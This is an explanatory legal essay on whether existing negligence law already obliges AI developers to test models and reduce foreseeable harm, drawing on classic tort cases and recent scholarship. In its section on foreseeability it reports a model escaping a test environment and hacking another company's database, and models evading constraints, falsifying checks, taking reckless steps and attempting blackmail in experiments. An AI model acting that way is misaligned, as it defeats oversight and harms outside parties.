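# Do existing duties of care already require AI developers and deployers to test their systems and reduce foreseeable harm?

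## What is a duty of care, and how could it require testing?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing certain kinds of harm to certain people. It belongs to tort law, the branch of civil law through which injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them. In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, judges developed most of this law case by case, and it binds drivers, builders and brewers without needing a statute that names them. The same law may also require the organisations that build AI systems (developers) and those that put them to use (deployers) to test what the systems can do and how they fail (evaluation), and to reduce the failures they could foresee (mitigation). These existing duties matter because statutes written for AI are recent and patchy. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial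 Intelligence* (2026), calls advance regulation of the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots "anemic", and finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to their developers.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty of care. Suppose a company releases a housework chatbot without checking how it answers questions about mixing cleaning products. A user asks how to get rid of bathroom mould, and the chatbot recommends using bleach together with an ammonia-based cleaner. The mixture gives off toxic gas, and the user's flatmate, who has never used the chatbot, ends up in hospital.

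To win, the flatmate must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care to avoid such an injury, breached that duty, and injured them as a result. Lord Atkin explained this requirement in the House of Lords case *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), and lawyers usually divide it into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Judges decide as a matter of law whether a duty exists. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. The paper adds that it remains to be seen how courts will formulate the duty for developers of the most capable AI systems.

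Someone who owes a duty of care breaches it by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires. The flatmate's lawyer would argue that poisonous mixtures are a familiar household danger and that an afternoon of test questions would have exposed the bad answer. The company would reply that people can ask a chatbot anything and no tester can try every question. How much testing is enough is a large, separate question.

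The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the common law, splits causation into two parts, which Whitfield & Eddy's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* calls factual cause and scope of liability. Factual cause depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the alleged carelessness is a failure to test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable test would have turned up the bad answer, and that a careful company would then have fixed the chatbot or held it back. If the chatbot gave that answer once in a million conversations, a reasonable round of testing might well have missed it, in which case skipping the testing made no difference. Scope of liability limits the claim to the risks that made the conduct careless, such as gas poisoning. If the flatmate had merely tripped over the bucket, the company would have a good defence.

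A negligence claim requires damage. If the chatbot gave the same answer to a thousand users and none of them followed it, the company would have been just as careless but would owe no compensation. Physical injury plainly counts as damage, but economic loss and emotional injury count only in narrow circumstances. On Ramakrishnan's reading, a consumer defrauded by a negligently built AI sales agent may therefore have no negligence claim.

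### How makers came to owe care to strangers

In the nineteenth century the flatmate would probably have lost on the question of duty. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver was hurt when his coach broke down, and he sued the man who had contracted with the Postmaster-General to keep it in repair. The English court rejected the claim because the driver had no contract with that man. Lord Abinger predicted "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if every passenger or passer-by could sue. New York's courts made an exception for things dangerous in themselves. In one case, a dealer who had sold the poison belladonna labelled as dandelion extract had to compensate a patient who had bought it from someone else.

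*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, made that exception much wider. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out when the spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not tested it. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defective wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, for New York's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to users, "irrespective of contract", if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. The danger must be probable, not merely possible.

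Cardozo then wrote that Buick was "not at liberty to put the finished product on the market" without subjecting its components to "ordinary and simple tests". The supplier's good reputation did not excuse Buick from testing. Neither did the supplier's record, though the dissenting chief judge stressed that it had supplied eighty thousand wheels and none had previously proved to be made of defective wood. Cardozo wrote that the amount of inspection a maker owes varies with the nature of the thing inspected, and that "the more probable the danger, the greater the need of caution."

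The House of Lords reached a similar conclusion on broader grounds. In August 1928 Mrs Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a café in Paisley. The bottle was of dark opaque glass, and as the friend poured out the rest, a decomposing snail floated out. Mrs Donoghue claimed £500 from the manufacturer, David Stevenson, and much of her pleading concerned inspection. She alleged that he left washed bottles where snails could reach them, that he should have had an efficient system for inspecting bottles before filling and before sealing, and that the snail's trail would have revealed it. She also said he should have used clear glass to make inspection easier.

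The Lords held, by three to two, that these allegations, if true, gave her a claim. Under Atkin's general test, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely and directly affected that they ought to have that person in mind. Lord Buckmaster dissented, seeing no limit to such a duty: "If one step, why not fifty?" He also agreed with a Scottish judge who had thought it close to outrageous to hold a firm responsible for every bottle it sold across the country. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could make the same argument more strongly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges still sometimes limit liability for very large harms because it seems "enormous" or "indeterminate".

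Not knowing about the defect was no defence for Buick, and Atkin would not have accepted it as a defence from a British manufacturer either. He discussed a 1913 case in which a ginger-beer bottle had burst. The jury found the makers negligent for not taking proper steps to discover whether the bottle was defective, but the judge ruled for them because they had not known of the flaw. Atkin said he would have held them to a duty of care. Even Buckmaster accepted that, where a duty to examine exists, carelessly failing to discover a defect is just as negligent as building it in.

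Under both opinions, a maker may not be liable if it can expect someone else to check the product. Cardozo distinguished an earlier case about an exploding boiler partly because the buyer had tested it and the manufacturer knew that its own test was not the last. Atkin confined his rule for manufacturers to goods that reach the consumer with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination", and he wondered whether Buick would have lost in Britain, where the dealer's chance to examine the car might have mattered. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a business customer able to test a chatbot before offering it to the public, but hardly about a member of the public who uses it.

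*MacPherson* is firmer authority for testing in particular than *Donoghue*, because a jury heard evidence about inspection and found for the plaintiff. In *Donoghue*, the Lords only assumed that Mrs Donoghue's facts were true in order to decide the point of law. According to the Insurance Institute of London, Stevenson died soon after the decision and his executors settled. There was no trial, so no court decided whether a careful ginger-beer maker would have found the snail.

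### Why skipping a test is more than an omission

An old objection to this is that the common law does not generally require people to look after one another. Francis Bohlen, quoted in Abraham and Kendrick (2023), wrote in 1908 that no distinction was more deeply rooted in the common law than the one between active misconduct that injures others and passive failure to help or protect them. British judges still draw this distinction, though Lords Leggatt and Burrows (2024), in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, prefer to distinguish making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit. The UK Supreme Court's summary of their judgment gives the general rule that, subject to exceptions, nobody owes a duty of care to protect another person from injury. For example, a strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown ordinarily commits no tort. Lawyers call a duty to act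 an affirmative duty, which in the strict sense means a duty to protect someone from a risk that one did not create.

The company in the invented case created the danger by releasing the chatbot, so its failure to test differs from the swimmer's failure to rescue. It is more like a driver hitting a pedestrian after failing to brake. Failing to brake is also an omission, but we treat it as part of driving carelessly, not as a failure to rescue the pedestrian. In the same way, skipping the test is part of releasing the chatbot carelessly.

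Cardozo knew of the objection. He cited the criticism that a broad English formula of 1883 would force everyone to take "affirmative precautions" for their neighbours, and he allowed that the formula might need qualifying, but he adopted its underlying principles. His own wording largely avoids the problem because the duty it describes arises from putting the product on the market. A company therefore has no duty to the flatmate to test a chatbot it never releases, and it can comply by not releasing the chatbot if testing is too expensive.

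It is harder to say whether a developer owes a duty when someone else's wrongdoing creates the danger, for instance when a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that many courts would hear a claim against the developer if the misuse was foreseeable, and that others would refuse. The answer is clearer for a rival company that happened to notice the chatbot's advice about bleach and said nothing. It would generally owe the flatmate no duty of care, because it did not contribute to the risk.

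### Four meanings of "the law requires testing"

When people say that the law requires a company to test, they may mean any of four things, and the differences between them matter.

- **A regulator can order it.** A public authority can demand the test before release and penalise a company that skips it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The European Union's AI Act contains a duty of this type: producers of high-risk systems, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, note, must carry out conformity assessments before deployment.
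- **A court can order it.** A judge can issue an injunction, an order to a particular defendant, to run the test or to keep the product off the market until it has done so. Disobedience is contempt of court.
- **Omitting it leads to damages if harm follows.** Nobody intervenes beforehand. If the untested product injures someone, the missing test helps to prove breach, and the company pays.
- **Omitting it loses a defence.** Some rules let a defendant defeat or reduce a claim by proving that it took certain precautions. A company may lawfully go without the test, but then it has to face the claim without that protection.

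*MacPherson* and *Donoghue* were both claims for damages, brought after MacPherson's accident and Mrs Donoghue's illness. No judge ordered Buick to test its wheels in future, so a manufacturer willing to pay for the injuries could have kept fitting untested ones. Cardozo still called vigilance "a duty" and described it as already binding on Buick when it sold the car, although only an injured person could enforce it, and only after the injury.

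A regulator's rules are ex ante regulation, meaning that they apply before any harm occurs and a public authority enforces them. They also differ from liability in who decides what a proper test is. A regulator can write the test down in advance, whereas under negligence the developer has to predict what a jury that knows about the injury will think reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts often treat violating a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, while complying with one usually does not by itself protect a company from liability. A developer could therefore pass every test a regulator requires and still be found liable to the flatmate.

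### The bodies of law

Negligence law applies to anyone whose conduct foreseeably endangers others, and the injured person enforces it by suing. Four other bodies of law are also relevant to AI testing.

Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause without proof that they were careless. It applies to certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and the injured person enforces it by suing. Thorough testing may prevent an accident, but it is not a defense if one happens.

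Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable to people harmed by defective products. The American Law Institute's basic rule, which Open Casebook quotes, covers anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". American state courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, according to Ramakrishnan.

Professional negligence is negligence by people who offer skilled services, such as doctors and lawyers. Courts judge them against competent members of their profession, and a patient or client who suffers harm can sue.

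The laws of war bind states, their armed forces and the other parties to an armed conflict. Those who plan attacks must take feasible precautions, meaning the steps practicable in the circumstances to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. States do most of the enforcement, through military discipline, criminal trials and claims against one another. International tribunals sometimes enforce these laws too, but injured civilians can rarely sue.

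## Do AI developers owe a duty of care, and to whom?

In the United States, an AI developer almost certainly owes a duty of care to anyone its systems might physically injure. Section 7 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out the general rule that a person or company ordinarily has to take reasonable care "when the actor's conduct creates a risk of physical harm". Physical harm means bodily injury or damage to property. The rule covers every kind of activity, so an injured person doesn't need a precedent about AI.

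State courts can depart from the Restatement, which is not a statute. Section 7 also lets a judge deny the duty for a whole class of cases when a clear principle or policy warrants it. A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and fell critically ill. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly out of concern for free speech. Ramakrishnan accepts that the First Amendment might also protect the developer of a chatbot that calls a poisonous mushroom edible. The comparison is imperfect because the publisher was passing on an author's words, whereas the chatbot's answer comes from a system that the developer trained.

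Ramakrishnan says that only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers, because every other kind of tort liability requires a step that American courts have not firmly taken. Product liability requires them to treat a model as a product, and strict liability requires them to class AI development as abnormally dangerous. Vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, requires them to treat a model as something like an employee.

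### Harm without a sale

The general duty of care arises from risky conduct alone, whereas product liability requires someone to sell or distribute a product. A company that never releases a model can therefore owe the duty if it uses the model itself. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model in-house and uses it on public message boards to sell subscriptions to its other chatbots. The model encourages a psychotic man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. Although the developer never sold the model, it exposed the brother to a risk of injury, so it owes him reasonable care.

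The duty also covers storage of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. If a developer guards the weights of a dangerous model poorly and an employee steals them, the people the thief injures can argue that the developer's carelessness made the crime possible. Injured people can make the same argument if a foreign adversary intercepts the weights on their way to a government laboratory for classified testing.

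A developer that releases a model openly, by publishing its weights for anyone to download, may fall outside product liability if it has no commercial motive, but negligence law still applies. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, an open model induces a teenager who downloaded it to harm themselves, because the developer had not adequately tested it for that tendency. The developer can't watch the conversation, block the account or correct the copy on the teenager's computer, so it has to exercise almost all of its care before release.

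### Money and emotional distress

The duty is much narrower when nobody suffers physical harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that deceives a customer and takes their money. A human salesman who did this would be liable for deceit. But the customer can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person, and the developer never meant to deceive anyone, so the customer would have to sue the developer for negligence. American courts seldom allow negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property.

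In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on accountants' careless audit of a company's books. Cardozo had extended Buick's duty to strangers fifteen years earlier, but he refused to extend the accountants' duty to the lender, which had no contract or other special relationship with them. He feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ramakrishnan illustrates the odd result for AI with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. If somebody trades on the parrot's remarks and loses money, the parrot's owner owes them nothing, and existing doctrine puts the developer of the fraudulent sales agent in the same position.

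His other main example is a carelessly released model that turns its conversations with a child sexual and leaves the child severely distressed. Negligence law protects people from emotional harm only in certain situations, such as when someone's carelessness puts them in physical danger or kills a close relative in front of them. Some relationships also create a duty to avoid emotional harm, such as a mortician's with a dead person's family, but a seller's relationship with a customer rarely does. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant owed no such duty to vegetarians who were upset to learn that it had served them meat. If the child then harmed themselves, the injury would be physical and the general duty would apply.

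To fill these gaps, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human behaved the same way. The defrauded customer and the distressed child could then sue, but only if the developer had been careless. He would not impose a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, and a general duty might let them sue. A general duty not to enable fraud might make a programming teacher liable if a pupil later became a fraudster.

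One of his arguments is that developers who promised governments they would guard against such behaviour should not be able to deny responsibility for it. This argument is fairly weak because, as he concedes, victims could rarely show that they had relied on the promise. The comparison with employers is stronger. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim for purely economic loss against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer that had found a model deceiving people in its own evaluations would be in a similar position. However, an employee's record is more specific than a model's general tendency, and the wider duty is so far only a scholar's proposal.

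### Crimes committed with a model

In American law, a criminal's use of a model to hurt someone doesn't always relieve the developer of responsibility. Under the Institute's older *Restatement (Second)*, a defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the widow of a man killed by anthrax sent through the post alleged that it had come from a government laboratory with poor security. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding such material owes a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer storing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon looks quite similar, at least if the danger is well documented. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known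 biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point.

Courts are more cautious about imposing a duty on those who supply ordinary goods and services. They have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have driving licences, even though some unlicensed buyers will foreseeably crash. The concern is that almost anything useful helps somebody do harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner becomes able to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable just because the model taught the beginner well. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves open how far their duty extends.

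Negligent entrustment, a narrower route, makes someone liable for handing a dangerous thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a friend who is plainly drunk. The car need not be defective. By analogy, a developer might be liable for giving an outside firm private access to a model too dangerous for public release without checking the firm's security or competence. The doctrine is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot subscription, since the developer usually knows nothing about a new customer. But unlike a car dealer, who loses control of the car at the sale, a chatbot company provides its service anew with each answer. If the company has noticed a user spending a week openly planning an attack, continuing to answer looks more like lending the car to the drunk friend.

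### Would a chatbot company have to warn anyone?

A duty to refuse further help is easier to justify than a duty to warn the person in danger. The leading case on warnings is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this may mean warning the victim or telling the police.

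The duty in *Tarasoff* is an affirmative duty, because the therapist had not created the danger. The court based it on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Some people confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist, and the companies that run them can store the conversations, search them automatically, suspend accounts and direct users to mental-health services. In some respects, these companies could intervene more easily than a therapist who sees a patient once a week.

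A chatbot company, however, has not examined the user, and no established professional standard exists for predicting violence from chat logs. People also write crime fiction, role-play and say things in anger. Suppose a monitoring system watches 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence, and it wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It would raise about 100,000 false alarms to find at most 100 real plans. Reporting every alarm to the police would expose many innocent people's private conversations. A duty of reasonable care might instead require a trained person to review the most serious cases and report only specific threats against identifiable victims. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability in roughly this way.

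A developer that publishes a model's weights usually can't see users' conversations, so it would rarely learn of a threat that could trigger a duty modelled on *Tarasoff*. Such a duty is also unnecessary where the chatbot itself made the danger worse. One pending lawsuit over a killing alleges that a chatbot told a delusional man that his mother was plotting against him. If it did, the developer helped to create the risk, and the general duty of care is the natural starting point.

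### How exactly must a developer foresee the harm?

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that controls the appliances in someone's home. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove and sets fire to something nearby. The developer might say nobody could have predicted that the agent would turn on that stove at that moment, through computations that even its engineers can't reconstruct. The resident might reply that an agent in charge of a stove could obviously start a fire. Both may be right, so the result depends on how precisely a court describes the event.

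American courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and scope of liability, which they often call proximate cause. For breach, they rarely require the exact injury to be foreseeable. A drunk driver who hits a mailbox has been as careless as an equally drunk driver who kills two teenagers. For proximate cause, courts commonly ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk, though an unforeseeable type of injury or a strange enough chain of events can defeat the claim.

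Courts differ most over duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty analysis, as the *Restatement (Third)* recommends, but most states have kept it. According to a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which Abungu summarises, most courts look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently ask whether the conduct created a general type of danger. Where foreseeability is part of duty, a judge who finds the stove fire unforeseeable can end the case before a jury considers whether the developer should have tested the agent.

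Several scholars think AI makes foreseeability a serious obstacle for victims. Yavar Bathaee, for example, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a model will do when its own builders can't. Abungu answers that the builders chose to be in that position. Engineers make what he calls "abstraction choices" when they decide what a design will specify and what it will leave out. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that it turns water and beans into coffee, but not where the beans come from. Developers of large neural networks similarly specify a goal and let training find the means, because this gives better performance than simpler models that people can inspect. They also choose to let agents act without step-by-step instructions. Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use opacity or autonomy as a defence after benefiting from both.

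Abungu considers the reply that companies are spending heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, but he thinks much of this work is meant to repair a problem they had already accepted for the sake of performance. He answers the reply that the whole industry builds models this way by pointing out that courts can find an industry's customs careless.

His argument gives a good reason not to treat opacity as an excuse, though it doesn't quite show that any particular harm was foreseeable. Someone who chooses to walk through a wood blindfolded is responsible for being unable to see, but we still need some reason to expect other people on the path. Developers also can't always realistically choose a system that is easier to inspect. A decision tree is easy to inspect, but it can't do most of what people want from a general-purpose agent, so in many cases the real alternative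 was to give the agent fewer powers or not release it.

Other scholars reach a similar rule with less theory. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI resembles traditional products more than many lawyers assume and that tort law needs only targeted refinements. As Abungu describes his view, a developer can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable, even if the AI's particular mistake was surprising. Gabriel Weil wants judges deciding proximate cause to ask whether the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. But Weil has less confidence in negligence than Herbosch and favours strict liability for advanced AI, partly because it can be hard to prove that more testing would have prevented an injury.

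Abungu would apply the broad approach to duty. Courts taking that approach would accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment, which means pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended. The obvious objection is that this covers nearly everything an agent could do wrong, so foreseeability would barely limit liability. Ramakrishnan adds that the possible misuses of general-purpose models are so varied that developers may struggle to anticipate them or insure against them.

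Abungu replies that the developer could still dispute foreseeability before the jury, under breach and proximate cause. That seems a sufficient answer on duty. His proposal would bring other states closer to Arizona and Wisconsin, where courts don't consider foreseeability when deciding duty and developers can still win on the facts. But a category as broad as agents sometimes hurting people would be of little use in judging breach, because it doesn't show a developer what to test. A developer can test for the risk that an agent with control of a stove might start a fire, and that risk also suggests an easy precaution, such as requiring the resident's approval before the stove comes on. The category should probably be specific enough to point to a test or a safeguard.

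### How a published incident changes what is foreseeable

Courts judge foreseeability by what a defendant knew or should have known at the time, so each published failure makes it harder to argue that a similar one was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. He calls it the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a leading AI company and causing trouble outside it.

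Developers already had some warning. That May, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which Ramakrishnan quotes. AI companies had told METR that they had seen models get around constraints, falsify checks and take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Models had also attempted blackmail in artificial experiments, though researchers dispute what those show.

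Before the July escape, a developer could have argued that a model attacking strangers during a test was a theoretical worry. Because the account of the escape is public, that argument is now very difficult for any developer that tests a similarly capable model, even if that developer has had no such incident itself. Published research can also weaken a developer's excuse for trusting a particular safeguard. Ramakrishnan notes that the protections trained into a model may degrade as a user keeps interacting with it. A developer that relied only on such training would have trouble saying that it had no reason to expect failure.

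The July escape doesn't settle whether every later harm was foreseeable. If an escaped model disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family would argue that the death followed from the same sort of intrusion. The developer would reply that the earlier model had broken into a database, not a system that keeps patients alive. A jury could reasonably side with the family, because the danger of a hospital losing its computers is obvious, but the July escape alone would not prove that the death was foreseeable.

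A company may have no negligence claim if an AI model repeatedly enters its database but damages nothing. The company might spend a great deal of money finding out what happened and protecting itself, but Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers it no remedy, however foreseeable that expense has become.

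## How much testing and mitigation counts as reasonable care?

Nobody can test everything that people might ask a general-purpose model to do, so a court has to decide when a developer has done enough. The best-known American method, from the 1947 barge case United States v. Carroll Towing, weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss from its sinking because the bargee, the man who looked after it, was absent. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour in January 1944 after men from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it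 afloat, but the bargee had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that a bargee, the worker who tends the barge, should have been aboard during working hours in daylight because the harbour was crowded and wartime traffic kept barges moving. He left open whether a bargee had to be there at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

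### Weighing a test against the harm it prevents

The formula makes most sense when a court compares the cost of an extra precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.4% by spending $2 million on an evaluation and the fix it prompts. The expected harm would fall from $5 million to $2 million. Skipping the evaluation is careless because spending $2 million would prevent an expected $3 million in harm to other people.

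The formula compares the evaluation's cost with the $3 million in expected harm it prevents, not the whole $5 million, because a 0.4% risk remains. If the evaluation cost $4 million, the formula wouldn't require it. Nor would the formula require a second $2 million evaluation that cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.2%, because that would prevent only $1 million in expected harm.

For catastrophic risks, the same reasoning can justify very expensive precautions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. An advanced safety programme costing $50 million would reduce the chance of that damage to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million would reduce it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more but prevents a further $800 million of expected harm.

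The burden includes both the testers' wages and the consequences of fixing the problems they find. Testing prevents harm only if the developer acts on the results, and a fix may delay the release or make the model refuse harmless requests. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should also consider a model's benefits to the wider public. Criminals can use a model that finds software flaws to break into computers, but defenders can use it to repair the flaws first, so a safeguard that blocks both groups also deprives the public of some protection.

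A jury may never hear of the formula. Under California's standard instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. Lawyers can still use the formula to explain why a particular test was or wasn't worth running.

### When nobody knows the risk

A developer often can't know P, the 1% in the example, until it has run the test. Suppose a new model may have a hidden flaw, a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing the $500 million harm, and the evaluation would catch the flaw six times in ten. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten, the overall risk is 1% and the evaluation reduces it to 0.4%, as before. If the chance is only one in a hundred, the same evaluation reduces the expected harm by $300,000, which doesn't justify its $2 million cost. The evaluation breaks even when the chance of a flaw is about one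 in fifteen. Before testing, two sensible engineers could easily disagree about whether the chance is above or below that.

The developer can't treat the risk as zero just because it hasn't tested for it. Its uncertainty is a good reason to start with cheap tests. A rough trial that cost $100,000 and caught the flaw only three times in ten would be worth running even if the chance of a flaw were one in a hundred. A worrying result would then justify the larger evaluation. The simple tests that Cardozo expected of Buick fit this reasoning. The formula is much less helpful when nobody has a basis for estimating the danger, and a jury may then rely heavily on what other developers do.

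### When the whole industry lags behind

Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't bind a court. The leading case, another of Hand's, arose in March 1928, when the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York and two of the barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no proper radio receivers, so their masters missed an evening forecast of stronger winds. Carriers customarily relied on crews to bring their own radios.

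In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand nevertheless held that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some precautions, he said, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The case was strictly about whether the tugs were fit for sea, but American courts now cite it in many kinds of negligence case.

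There was also good evidence that a radio would have made a difference. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of a milder forecast in the morning, and the master of the *Montrose* said he would have done so too if he had received the evening forecast. Someone suing over a skipped AI evaluation would need similar evidence that the evaluation would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan mentions Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to delay the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities. If another company released a similar model without checking for those abilities, a claimant could use Anthropic's delay as such evidence.

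Judges are reluctant to find a whole industry careless, and a federal appeals court warned in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996) that they need good reason to do so. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects courts to excuse a developer for not using new research that is not yet well established in practice. But he thinks ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, even for an unpaid hobbyist. Failing to use a month-old method for reading a model's internal states is a much weaker basis for a claim than a tug owner's failure to carry a radio in 1928, when radios were easy to buy.

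### Safety frameworks, system cards and statutes

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. They also publish system cards, which report test results for a particular model. Standards bodies publish more general guidance. Either side in a lawsuit may find these documents useful.

Claimants can argue that a widely followed practice is the minimum that reasonable care requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally regard failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most leading developers test how their models treat suicidal users in long conversations, a developer that doesn't will have to explain why. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework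 from NIST, the American standards agency, already carry legal force.

A court could consider that framework, but a claimant would struggle to show that a developer had fallen short of it. As Choi points out, it lists broad aims such as safety and fairness, and leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". It also acknowledges that experts don't agree on reliable ways to measure these qualities. A standard that named a test and a passing score would help a jury much more.

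Developers can also cite the same material in their defense. In *Negligence & AI*, a litigator's guide for companies, Och (2026) expects defendants to argue that they followed prevailing practice or that no settled standard existed at the time. Choi thinks compliance with a useful standard could be persuasive evidence of care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, compliance can't be conclusive.

A company's own promises may also count against it. Och warns that claimants may present an internal policy or a public commitment to best practice as a duty the company set for itself and failed to meet. Suppose a company promises a month of outside testing before each major release, but its managers cut this to three days to beat a competitor. The promise suggests that the company's own staff thought a month was necessary. It shouldn't settle the case, because a company may promise more than the law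 requires, and automatically punishing it for falling short would encourage vaguer promises. Och advises companies to write realistic policies and carry them out. Even a company that publishes nothing has to meet the standard of a reasonably careful developer.

Violating a safety statute usually hurts a defendant's case more than breaking a promise. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, the violation can prove breach by itself, so the jury doesn't need to weigh costs against risks. Traffic laws are the usual example. The doctrine applies only if the statute aims to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that happened. If a law required developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, skipping that test wouldn't prove negligence towards a person poisoned because a model gave bad cleaning advice. The doctrine also works best with precise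 rules, but the first American statutes on advanced AI largely let developers write their own safety protocols.

### Should developers answer to a professional standard?

Some scholars would give common practice a bigger role. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) suggest judging AI developers by a professional standard modelled on the one for doctors. Under what Choi calls customary care, professionals are liable when they depart from their profession's established practice. Where practitioners disagree, they can avoid liability by following a recognised minority school. This standard nearly reverses *The T.J. Hooper*, because a tug owner judged this way could have defended itself by proving that other tugs relied on their crews' radios.

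Choi thinks customary care may suit AI because methods change quickly and a single standard would be hard to apply across so many uses. Engineers would have to testify about what the industry actually does, which would make its practices more public. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, and he suggests drawing up a list of them, as some organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity. Professional status might also help the customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, since the usual bar on claims for purely economic loss doesn't apply to professional malpractice.

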